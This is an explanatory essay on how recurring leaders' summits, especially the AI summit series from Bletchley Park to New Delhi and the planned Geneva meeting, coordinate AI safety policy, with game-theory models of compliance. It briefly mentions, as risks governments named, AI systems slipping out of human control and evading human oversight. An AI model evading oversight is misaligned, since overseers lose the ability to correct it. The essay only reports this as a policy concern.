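# Recurring leaders' summits as forums for coordinating AI safety policy

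## How recurring leaders' summits work

At a leaders' summit, heads of state or government negotiate in person and usually issue a joint text, called a declaration or communiqué. Many summits recur. The leaders of seven wealthy democracies have met as the G7 since the 1970s, the leaders of the largest economies have met as the G20 since the 2008 financial crisis, and the states that joined the UN's climate treaty hold a conference almost every year. A series on AI began in November 2023, when the British government brought ministers, company executives and a smaller group of leaders to Bletchley Park. Summits in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) followed. Geneva is to host the next one in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates the one after in 2028.

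The AI summit series began with a focus on safety, or how to keep the most capable general-purpose systems ("frontier AI") from doing serious harm. A handful of companies in a few countries build these systems, but the harm could fall anywhere, so a rule that only one government adopts leaves much of the risk in place. Governments and companies also want different things from AI. Whether leaders who meet once a year can bring them to a common policy depends a good deal on the institutions and procedures around the meeting. Most of these are older than AI, and the public rarely sees them.

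### One summit year

The G20 summit in New Delhi in September 2023 is a good example of how recurring leaders' summits work. It was unrelated to the AI summit held in the same city in 2026.

India became host of the G20 by rotation. The G20 explains on its website that it has no permanent secretariat or staff and that the presidency passes each year to a country from a different regional group. Leaders adopted this system of five groups at Cannes in 2011. The country holding the presidency organises the meetings, invites guests and proposes the agenda.

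According to *The G20*, Bradlow's explainer for the South African Institute of International Affairs, the presidency then writes "issues notes" covering unfinished business from earlier years and whatever the host wants to add. Working groups of officials discuss the notes, and their chairs report to the deputies of the relevant ministers, who try to narrow the disagreements before the ministers meet. The ministers issue a communiqué if they all agree; otherwise, the minister in the chair publishes a summary. The work is divided into two tracks, one for finance ministries and central banks and another, run by the leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, for nearly everything else.

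The G20 holds more than 100 meetings in a year, according to Bradlow. India's presidency reported over 200 meetings in 60 cities, in a summary that the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto keeps online. Carnegie India (2023) reviewed fifteen sets of outcomes from that year's ministerial meetings, fourteen of them from the sherpa track.

By July the sherpas had a draft declaration, and India's Press Information Bureau (2023) reported that more than 120 delegates worked on it over four days in Hampi, two months before the summit. In such drafts, negotiators put disputed words in square brackets, often with the rival versions side by side, so a sentence can contain "shall", "should" and "may" until somebody gives way. Much of a sherpa's work is getting brackets removed. The Russian sherpa, Denis Agafonov, described the same stage of the 2026 cycle in Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту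 G20 все идет по плану* (2026). He said the United States had written a draft from what experts and ministers had already agreed, and the sherpas met in Washington on 1–2 October to identify their remaining differences, some in substance and others only in wording.

At the G20's New Delhi summit, the last disputed paragraphs were those on Russia's war in Ukraine. India's sherpa, Amitabh Kant, said they took 200 hours of negotiation, 300 bilateral meetings and 15 drafts, according to Dikshit (2023) in The Tribune. The leaders then adopted the whole declaration on the first day, so officials had written nearly all of it before the leaders met. Leaders settle what their officials could not, and they can do this by conceding on one subject in return for something on another, which negotiators call issue linkage. They also talk in private, which G20 governments value highly. In the survey behind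 the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review* (2025), a stocktaking of the group's first full round of presidencies, nine in ten members rated the leaders' summits an effective format. However, these are participants' opinions of their own meetings and are weak evidence of results.

After the summit, the work returns to ministers and working groups under a new chair. Follow-up is the weakest part of the process. No permanent office checks what each member has done, and 35% of the members in the same survey thought that the G20 had not been effective in carrying out earlier commitments. The group maintains continuity mainly through the troika, in which the previous, current and next hosts work together. In principle, this lets a country pursue its priorities for three years instead of one. In practice, Bradlow writes, the troika's influence depends on how much the current host wants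 it to matter and how much effort the other two make. Fewer than half of the members told the South African Presidency that the troika had been effective in following up past commitments.

The G20 handover at the end of 2025 showed how fragile the arrangement is. The United States took over from South Africa on 1 December and announced that it would not invite the South African government to any meetings during its year as host, according to Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*. The troika therefore lost its previous host. Washington also cut 16 working groups to four tracks and dropped expansive climate finance targets from the core agenda, as NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* reported. A host can keep a subject off the agenda for a year, although it cannot force the other members to agree to anything.

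### What consensus does to a text

Summit participants seldom vote. They adopt a text by consensus, which means that nobody objects strongly enough to block it, so each participant has something close to a veto. Drafters therefore look for wording that the least willing participant will accept. They weaken verbs, remove names, and qualify burdensome commitments with phrases such as "as appropriate".

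In 2023, G20 members accepted softer paragraphs on Ukraine and kept a joint declaration that also dealt with climate finance, cryptocurrency and the reform of development banks. Dikshit's sources saw the West as having stepped back from its insistence on criticising Russia. Ukraine had no part in the negotiations, and its spokesman, quoted in The Irish Times' *G20 leaders agree joint declaration after deal on Ukraine statement* (2023), thanked its friends for having "tried to include strong formulations in the text". Without the softer paragraphs, there might have been no joint text on any of these subjects.

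When members cannot agree on a text, the host has to decide how to proceed. G20 foreign ministers failed to agree in Atlanta in late October 2026, so the United States published a chair's statement instead. *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, from the Rio Times' automated newsroom, explains that such a statement, unlike an agreed declaration, commits only the country that wrote it. France, which hosted the G7 at Evian in June 2026, dropped the general communiqué during preparations and published nine texts on single themes to avoid displaying the differences between the United States and its allies, according to diplomatic sources cited in Xinhua's *No final communique issued at Evian G7 summit* (2026). South Africa took the riskiest course in November 2025, when it had the G20 adopt a declaration although the United States had stayed away and opposed parts of it.

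A joint text is therefore a poor measure of what a summit achieved. President Macron could point to consensus at Evian on Ukraine, strategic minerals and other issues without a communiqué, while leaders at other summits may agree on a full communiqué only by including sentences that commit them to little.

### Why declarations do not bind, and what gives them force anyway

A declaration adopted at a leaders' summit states what the leaders intend to do, but it does not legally bind their states, and no court will enforce it. A treaty is binding because the state has legally consented to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it under its own constitution. Lawyers often use the term "soft law" for written norms that people expect each other to follow but cannot enforce. A company's voluntary pledge at a summit works in much the same way.

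Because summit commitments are not binding, leaders can agree on a text in a year and need no parliament to approve it. Some G20 members told the South African Presidency that consensus had been possible over the years because the commitments did not bind, and they warned against stricter monitoring for that reason. If enforcement were added to the agreements, some governments might refuse to agree.

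Publicity is one of several things that can still give a declaration weight. In 2008 the G20 leaders promised to put up no new trade barriers, and the next year they asked the World Trade Organization and two other international bodies to report regularly on restrictions that members imposed. A government could break the promise, but the reports would make that public. About half of the members rate the pledge among the G20's most effective outcomes.

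When the next meeting is already scheduled, participants also know when they will have to show results and to whom. At Seoul in 2024, for example, AI companies promised to present frameworks for managing risk by the Paris summit nine months later. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo written shortly before Paris, credits the regular meetings with turning early discussions into firm commitments.

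Ministries also use declarations at home. An official arguing with another department for a policy can point out that the head of government has already agreed to it. The G20's 2019 AI Principles, which the group took from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), probably had this kind of effect. In the South African survey, three quarters of the members called the principles a milestone, but only two mentioned an influence on national policies. This is weak evidence of such an effect, given that the principles had been in circulation for six years.

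Finally, lawmakers and regulators can give a non-binding promise more legal weight. Velasco and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from the summits. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

### Four designs

The G7 is smaller and older than the G20, and even less formal. *France's action in the G7*, from the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, describes a group with no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members. The same seven countries still meet each year and host in a fixed order. Their sherpas meet four or five times a year, according to the G7 Research Group's *G7/8 Official-Level Meetings and Documents*. Broadly shared values and long habit make candid talk easier, but the group can make commitments only on behalf of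 these countries, which do not include China.

The G20 brings rivals together, and members and outside observers agree that this helped in the 2008 financial crisis. They disagree about the group's response to COVID-19, which a large majority of members list among its greatest achievements but Bradlow considers inadequate.

The UN climate conferences grew out of a treaty, the Framework Convention on Climate Change, which states concluded in 1992. Its secretariat organises the yearly conference of the parties, or COP. The convention obliges its parties to report on what they do, and they have attached later agreements to it, including the Paris Agreement of 2015. The drawback is size, since nearly 200 parties take part, and they too proceed by consensus because they never adopted a rule for voting on matters of substance.

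The AI summit series has the loosest arrangement of the four. The host decides whom to invite. Britain invited 28 participants to the ministerial day at Bletchley Park and a smaller group to the leaders' session, while France expected more than 90 countries in Paris. There is also no procedure for choosing the host. In Hindustan Times' *Switzerland expected to host 2027 AI Summit, announcement likely on Thursday* (2026), an Indian official compared the process to "putting your handkerchief on a bus seat to reserve it", meaning that a country signals its interest early and then negotiates with the others in line. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates both wanted 2027. Switzerland confirmed its offer in January 2026 with funding already in place, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), and its president announced in New Delhi three weeks later that it would host.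 The Emirates got the 2028 summit and a role as partner for Geneva, according to Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*.

That partnership is about the closest the series comes to a troika. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit and India co-hosted Paris, but India took no co-host for 2026. Swiss ministries are likewise handling the preparations for Geneva, led by a government delegate, the physicist Fabiola Gianotti. The main event has a budget of about 6 million francs, and the Federal Council has promised that sponsors will have no say over the agenda. Switzerland also chose the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

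| Series | Who takes part | Who hosts | Permanent secretariat | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven fixed members and the EU, plus guests | Members, in a fixed order | No | Candid talk among allies | Commitments from anyone outside, such as China |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, plus guests | A country from each regional group in turn | No | Getting rivals to act together in an economic crisis | Joint wording on political disputes; follow-up across presidencies |
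| UN climate conferences | All parties to the treaty | Volunteers, with regions taking turns | Yes, under the treaty | Regular reporting, broad legitimacy, later binding agreements | Speed, and ambitious texts that nearly every state will accept |
| AI summit series | Whoever the host invites, companies included | A volunteer that wins the others' support | No | A quick start, new subjects, company pledges | Holding the next host, or the next guest list, to earlier promises |

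### What "divergent interests" means

People who doubt that summits can coordinate AI policy often point to the participants' diverging interests. Those diverging interests involve at least three different problems, and a summit is much better suited to some than to others.

The mildest coordination problem is agreeing on a common standard. Suppose that two governments have each developed a test for whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. Both would gain from sharing one test, because they could compare results and companies would face a single procedure, but each would prefer that the other switch. Talks can drag on even when the parties share a goal. After the Atlanta meeting, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the ministers saw the same serious problem in disrupted supply routes, but "I cannot say we are aligned on how to solve it" (Qazinform, *U.S. puts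 economic growth at center of G20 talks*, 2026). Once the parties settle on a test, however, neither has a reason to abandon it, so a declaration that names the standard may be enough.

Companies may also fail to coordinate because they do not trust each other. Every leading AI company might prefer to hold back each new model until outside testers had finished with it, provided that its competitors did the same. But a company that waits alone loses customers, so if each suspects that the others will not wait, they all release early, which none of them wanted. Companies can reassure each other by making public promises at the same time and then providing evidence, such as published test results, that they are keeping them. Summits are a fairly easy place to make the promises, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere, between meetings.

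The hardest case is an agreement that each party would gain by breaking even if all the others kept it. If several states agree to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, a state that secretly exceeds the limit pulls ahead of those that observe it. Reassuring that state that the others will comply does not remove the temptation, because their compliance is what would give it the lead. The parties need a way to detect cheating and a penalty for it. A declaration alone provides neither, although supporters of regular summits argue that having to face the same governments again the next year is already a penalty.

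The same policy can pose different problems for different parties. A company with a comfortable lead may be willing to accept a delay for testing if it trusts the others to do the same. A rival that believes a few weeks' head start would win it the market has a motive to break the deal whatever the others do. Negotiators cannot easily tell which problem they face, because the rival will also say that its only worry is whether the others will comply.

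## What the AI summits have agreed since 2023

None of the texts governments have adopted at the four AI summits limits what a state or company may build. The summits have therefore not yet produced the hardest kind of agreement, one that each party would gain by breaking. The declarations describe risks and benefits and promise cooperation. Since 2024 they have become much vaguer about danger, while the number of countries endorsing them has roughly tripled.

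### Bletchley Park, November 2023

On its page *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the British government said it wanted participants in the first summit to consider the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development", and to discuss how internationally coordinated action could reduce them. Britain capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Both the United States and China attended.

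The governments agreed to a declaration on the first day. The UK government's online version, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists 28 countries and the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

Much of the declaration is about frontier AI, which the participants defined to include some narrower systems that could also do serious harm. They worried that people might misuse such systems on purpose or lose control of systems that do not do what their makers intend, and they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They saw a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and said that companies building unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" to make them safe, for instance by testing them.

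The governments made modest commitments in response. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each develop their own policies, "recognising our approaches may differ". They encouraged companies to be open, in ways that suited the context, about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration sets no test that a model must pass and no deadline, apart from the expectation of meeting again in 2024. It also favourably mentions "pro-innovation" regulation and helping developing countries to use AI. Later hosts who wanted to talk about growth and access could cite the first declaration in support, even though it was mostly about safety.

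On the second day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met a smaller group to discuss testing. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's chair's statement on that session, lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. They recognised the importance of bringing governments and AI developers together on the safety testing of new models. China, which supported the summit's broad statement about risk, is not listed and had no part in this more practical statement.

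### The first institutes and the safety report

Two results of the Bletchley summit have outlasted the host's interest in safety. The first is a new kind of government body, the AI safety institute. Britain launched one to test advanced systems, and by the Seoul summit the United States, Japan and Singapore had their own, according to a UK government press release. Several of these institutes now work together in a network. Changing political priorities have affected them too, and days after the Paris summit Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. CSIS noted that China had announced a counterpart, which works somewhat differently from the British and American institutes. Because an institute has its own staff and budget, it can keep testing models in a year when the summit host prefers to focus on other topics.

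The other is the International AI Safety Report, a review of what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Governments agreed to support it at Bletchley, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, has led the work. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit. More than a hundred people worked on the first full edition, which came out shortly before the Paris summit. Neither Bengio nor the report had much influence on the official programme in Paris. He spoke at many side events, while the leaders talked mainly about investment and progress.

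The second edition appeared in early February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit, and the United States declined to back it. The findings do not depend on any government's approval, but the refusal weakens the report as a common starting point for negotiations, because most of the leading AI companies are American. A government that has not accepted the report's description of a risk can more easily dispute the need for a policy to address it.

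### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers met separately on the second. The Bletchley summit had focused on safety. At this one, President Yoon Suk Yeol proposed safety, innovation and inclusiveness as the three values that should guide AI, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024).

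The summit produced three government texts, all of which appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration and an annex to it. The declaration lists ten countries and the EU, the same eleven participants as the Bletchley statement on testing. All are American allies or close partners, so their agreement is weak evidence of what rivals would accept.

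Ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a separate statement, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024; copy kept by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications). Its list of participants is similar to Bletchley's, but adds Mexico and New Zealand and omits Brazil, Ireland and China. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement.

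The ministers went further on frontier risk than any other group of governments in the series. They agreed to work together on thresholds for "severe risk", the level at which a model's capabilities would be too dangerous without further safeguards. Examples of such capabilities included evading human oversight and helping someone make biological or chemical weapons. They also agreed to collaborate on guidelines for testing and evaluation, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

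The ministers agreed to develop proposals for a shared threshold but did not set one. Such a threshold would be a common standard, and a declaration alone can sustain that kind of agreement.

In Seoul, sixteen companies from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define the point at which a risk would become unmanageable, with input from governments and safety institutes. According to CSIS, many had published their promised frameworks by the time of the Paris summit. China was represented among the companies but not on the list of governments.

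### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted it to present AI as an opportunity. Its themes were innovation and investment, culture, the environment, and access to AI for poorer countries. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part on 10 and 11 February 2025, including several dozen heads of state. France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion. CSIS thought the meeting's size helped attract money but made consensus harder to reach.

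India co-hosted the summit, which ended with a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. China endorsed the statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Published counts of endorsers range from 60 (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*) to 64 (HRD, *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*), partly because news outlets treated bodies such as the EU and the African Union differently.

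The endorsers promised to widen access to AI, avoid excessive market concentration, and support good outcomes for workers. They also discussed AI's energy use for the first time in the series. Few concrete measures followed. CSIS listed a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, and more environmental work without substantial commitments.

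CSIS also wrote that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents, which is slightly too strong. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) quotes one of the priorities as AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". But the statement gave no comparable place to the ministers' work in Seoul on thresholds for severe risk.

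#### Why the United States refused

The US government did not give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, so the best evidence is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He told the other leaders that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he wanted AI to remain free of "ideological bias". Much of his criticism concerned European law. He objected to the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and to the cost for smaller firms of complying with the EU's privacy rules.

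Neither of these laws depended on the Paris statement, which could not have bound American companies. CSIS reported that Washington also disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These objections match the text more closely, but CSIS gave them as reported views, and no American official presented them as the formal reason for refusing to sign.

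#### Why Britain refused

Britain's complaint was almost the opposite. A government spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of the declaration, but that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and didn't adequately address harder questions about national security. Baroness Twycross, a minister, used nearly the same words five months later in a letter to Lord Effingham, an opposition peer who had raised the matter in Parliament. She added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity (Twycross, 2025).

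Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed Britain's refusal to sign, partly because it kept open opportunities to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that it had followed Washington and said the decision was about Britain's national interest. The government renamed the safety institute soon afterwards, which fits its emphasis on security but does not show whether Britain would have refused for that reason alone if the United States had signed.

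If the UK and US governments meant what they said, the French and Indian negotiators had little room to accommodate both. More detail on governance and security might have satisfied the UK, but more international obligations would have made the text even less attractive to the US.

People who wanted stronger safety measures were also unhappy with the statement. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, urged countries not to sign it because it was too vague. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for the series to end so that governments could concentrate on existing work at the UN and elsewhere. India had already agreed to host the next summit.

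### New Delhi, February 2026

India named its meeting the AI Impact Summit and made the spread of AI's benefits its main theme. It was the first summit in the series held in the Global South. More than 100 countries sent delegations, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended. An exhibition with over 300 exhibitors ran alongside the meetings, which began on 16 February and ended on 21 February, a day later than planned.

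Reported counts of the New Delhi Declaration's endorsers differ because India kept the list open. The first total, on 21 February, was 88 (86 countries and two international organisations), according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

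New Delhi's endorsers include the United States, Britain and China, as well as both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel. Of the 29 participants named in the Bletchley Declaration, only Nigeria and Türkiye are absent. By the number and variety of its endorsers, New Delhi was easily the most successful of the four summits.

#### How the safety language changed

The Bletchley Declaration mentions risk more than a dozen times. The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier", and it does not refer to thresholds, loss of control, biological weapons or any of the earlier summits. One of the summit's preparatory working groups dealt with "safe and trusted AI", but the corresponding heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI".

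The section under that heading has only two paragraphs. The endorsers recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation. They also recognised the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice.

In the Bletchley declaration, the governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of ways to address them, was "especially urgent". In the New Delhi declaration, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The later wording is weaker, since it refers only to security and doesn't call the work urgent.

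Elsewhere in the declaration, the endorsers mostly "take note" of initiatives in areas such as access to computing resources, scientific research and worker training, which in a diplomatic text means acknowledging them without promising support. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of only a few pages. AI companies also made two voluntary commitments in New Delhi, covering data on how people use AI and the testing of models in more languages and local settings (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, 2026).

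Officials had settled the declaration's text before the summit began. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft circulated to member states on 10 February, nine days before the leaders gathered, matches the adopted declaration apart from small corrections to spelling, grammar and punctuation. An earlier draft may have contained stronger language on safety, but any argument about it had ended before the summit.

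#### Why the holdouts came back

The declaration contains little that the US government had reportedly disliked in Paris. The words "inclusive", "diversity", "multilateral" and "equitable" are missing, and the endorsers promised to respect "national sovereignty". *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), an agency report in The Week, described a commitment to benefits "equitably shared across humanity", but the official text says "shared by humanity". The declaration still covers energy efficiency, chiefly as a matter of cost and local innovation. The US government could endorse this text without giving up any of its wider agenda in New Delhi, which was about growth and the export of American technology.

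Britain's decision is harder to reconcile with its explanation in Paris. The New Delhi Declaration offers no clear plan for global governance and does not contain the phrase "national security". Ministers may have wanted more from the Paris text than they could later hope to get from India. The American position may also have mattered more in Paris than Downing Street admitted. The public record does not show whether either explanation is right, but the two stated objections do not explain both decisions.

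The American endorsement also came in the same month that the United States refused to back the safety report. These decisions suggest that it was willing to stay in the summit series if it did not have to accept a shared account of AI's dangers.

### The four summits compared

| Summit | Host's aim | Main government texts | Endorsers | United States, Britain and China | Frontier AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
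| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Shared understanding of frontier risks and joint action on them | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | All three endorsed | Misuse, loss of control and possible catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Safety alongside innovation and inclusiveness | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | The United States and Britain endorsed both; China endorsed neither | Joint work on thresholds for severe risks and on testing |
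| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Investment, adoption and wider access | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60 countries, plus regional bodies | China endorsed; the United States and Britain refused | "Safe" as one of several desired qualities |
| New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | Spreading the benefits of AI | New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | All three endorsed | No mention; a short section on security |

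The record only partly supports the idea that larger summits produce weaker texts. Bletchley's participants included both the United States and China, and they described catastrophic harm in plain terms. Seoul's ministerial group was almost as large and went further, though without China. The text weakened sharply in Paris, where there were more participants and the host changed the subject. The US administration had also changed three weeks earlier. With only four summits, there is no good way to separate these causes.

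### The summits on military AI

The Bletchley series covers civilian technology, and its declarations contain no rules for armed forces. A separate series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, began in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before Bletchley. The Netherlands and South Korea started it to discuss how armed forces should use AI in areas such as targeting and decision support. Like the Bletchley declarations, its texts are not binding.

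In The Hague, both the United States and China endorsed a general call for the responsible military use of AI. At the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more practical "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither country endorsed the final document, and only a minority of the countries attending supported it.

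In New Delhi later that month, the United States and China both endorsed a declaration on sharing the benefits of AI, having stayed out of the text on how armed forces should behave. The military summits became more specific and lost their two most important participants, while the civilian summits kept both with a declaration that required very little. The two series involved different officials and interests, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a host can have trouble getting detailed commitments while keeping both powers involved.

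### Preparations for Geneva

Switzerland has put safety back on the agenda for the Geneva summit, which will be held at the Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets out two strategic priorities, which are to use AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for everyone and to foster its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The Swiss treat these as complementary and have deliberately left the programme open to respond to new developments. They have not said whether they will return to Bletchley's account of frontier risk or to the thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul.

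Fabiola Gianotti, the government's delegate, led the particle physics laboratory CERN near Geneva from 2016 to 2025. Many governments run CERN together, so she has experience of getting them to cooperate on technical work. Her task is to shape the summit's scientific and diplomatic direction, bring in senior participants and encourage initiatives that could become results. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups will be able to start discussions before June at a series of meetings called Road to Geneva.

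The Swiss government also lists "stable and effective processes" among its aims. Its budget of about 6 million francs covers only the main event, so it will need other governments to maintain any process it starts. The most important is the United Arab Emirates, its partner and the 2028 host, which would be free to drop the work.

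## The case for keeping the summit series and giving it more structure

Supporters of a standing series admit that one host can drop what another has started, but they see this as a reason to strengthen the series. They argue that officials tend to put off hard choices until a leader needs something to announce, and that a summit date gives every ministry and company the same deadline. The International AI Safety Report, for example, has followed the summit schedule.

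A summit can also serve as the deadline for promises made at the previous one, as Paris did for the companies' risk frameworks. Leaders who expect to deal with each other for years have more to lose by cheating, because they will need something from the same people next year.

### When the next meeting keeps states honest

The argument about cheating can be stated exactly in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a two-state version of the agreement to limit computing power, each state either keeps to the limit or secretly exceeds it each year. The table shows what state A gets, then what state B gets, using the numbers that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made familiar in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984).

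| | B keeps to the limit | B exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A exceeds it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any single year, a state does better by exceeding the limit whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other state complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the other exceeds the limit too. Both therefore exceed it and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by complying. This is the prisoner's dilemma, whose payoffs are the temptation to cheat (T = 5), the reward for cooperating (R = 3), the punishment when both cheat (P = 1) and the "sucker's payoff" for a state that cooperates alone (S = 0).

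If the states face the same choice every year, each can threaten the other. Say that each keeps to the limit until it catches the other exceeding it, and from then on exceeds it every year. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. A state that always keeps to the limit gets 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A state that cheats gets 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Honesty pays at least as well when

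d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

So cooperation can last if both governments value next year's payoff at half of this year's or more.

This works only if the other state discovers the breach within a year. If the cheat collects 5 for k years before anyone notices, the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 0.5, so d must be at least 0.71 for a two-year delay and 0.79 for a three-year delay. A government with a d of 0.6 would keep to the limit if it expected discovery by the next summit, because honesty is worth 7.5 to it and cheating 6.5. If discovery took two years, the government would cheat, because cheating would be worth 8.9.

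The AI summits have been slow to check on past promises. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi did not take up the Seoul ministers' promise on severe-risk thresholds, so the next real opportunity to ask about it will be in Geneva, three summits after Seoul. The wait between summits has grown each time, from about six months before Seoul to nearly nine before Paris, twelve before New Delhi and sixteen before Geneva.

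Elections also make the future less certain. If there is a chance p that a government will lose power before the next summit and that its successor will drop the agreement, the effective weight on the next round falls from d to d(1 − p). For a government with a d of 0.9 and a one-in-four chance of such a change, the weight is 0.675. That is enough to sustain cooperation if breaches come to light within a year, but not if they take two. The result is the same if the change might happen in the other country instead. If both governments face a one-in-four chance, the weight falls to 0.51, and cooperation barely survives even if breaches come to light within a year.

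Changes of government have already affected the series. The United States and Britain have both had one since the Bletchley Park summit, and Andy Burnham is now the British prime minister. But a new government does not always abandon its predecessor's policies. Britain, for example, kept its safety institute under a new name. The main risk is that a new government will drop the agreement, which is probably less likely when an office with its own staff is already doing the work.

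Cooperation can also fail even between patient governments if punishment is too brief or too mild. If the other state returns to the agreement after a single year of punishment, the cheating state gains 2 now and loses 2 next year. Because next year counts for less, cheating always leaves it better off. But a state that punishes a breach by exceeding the limit itself adds to the danger the limit was meant to reduce, so governments would probably choose a milder penalty, such as withholding test results, which deters less.

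Cooperation can also fail if cheating gives a state a lasting lead. In the example, the cheating state gets only 1 a year once the other state has caught it. If one secret training run gave it a permanent advantage worth more than 3 a year, even a very patient state would do better by cheating. Anyone who expects advanced AI to give a state such an advantage should have little confidence in regular meetings alone.

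### Hard bargaining and mistrust

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that a long future can also make agreements harder to reach. States have to settle the terms of an agreement before they can enforce it, and the longer they expect the terms to last, the more reason they have to hold out for good ones.

Suppose two governments want a common safety test, which would be worth 4 a year to the government whose test they adopt and 2 a year to the other. Let d be the value today of receiving 1 a year from now, so that a more patient government has a higher d. Giving in today is worth 2/(1 − d). Holding out for a year and then winning is worth 4d/(1 − d), which is more whenever d is above 0.5. A government with a d of 0.9 would wait up to six years if it were sure that the other would give in. Both governments can reason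 this way, so patience may prevent them from reaching an agreement, even though it would make them keep one.

The US response to the Paris and New Delhi declarations looks a little like this. The United States refused to endorse the first and a year later endorsed the second, which suited it better. But India had its own reasons for wanting a declaration about growth and access, and the public record does not show that India chose the wording to regain American support.

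Supporters of the series have a reasonable answer to Fearon as long as the texts remain non-binding. A declaration holds only until the next host drafts a new one, so a government that loses an argument over wording can try again a year later and has less reason to hold out. Any gains other governments made are also temporary. If reformers make summit commitments last, they should expect governments to bargain harder over them at the start.

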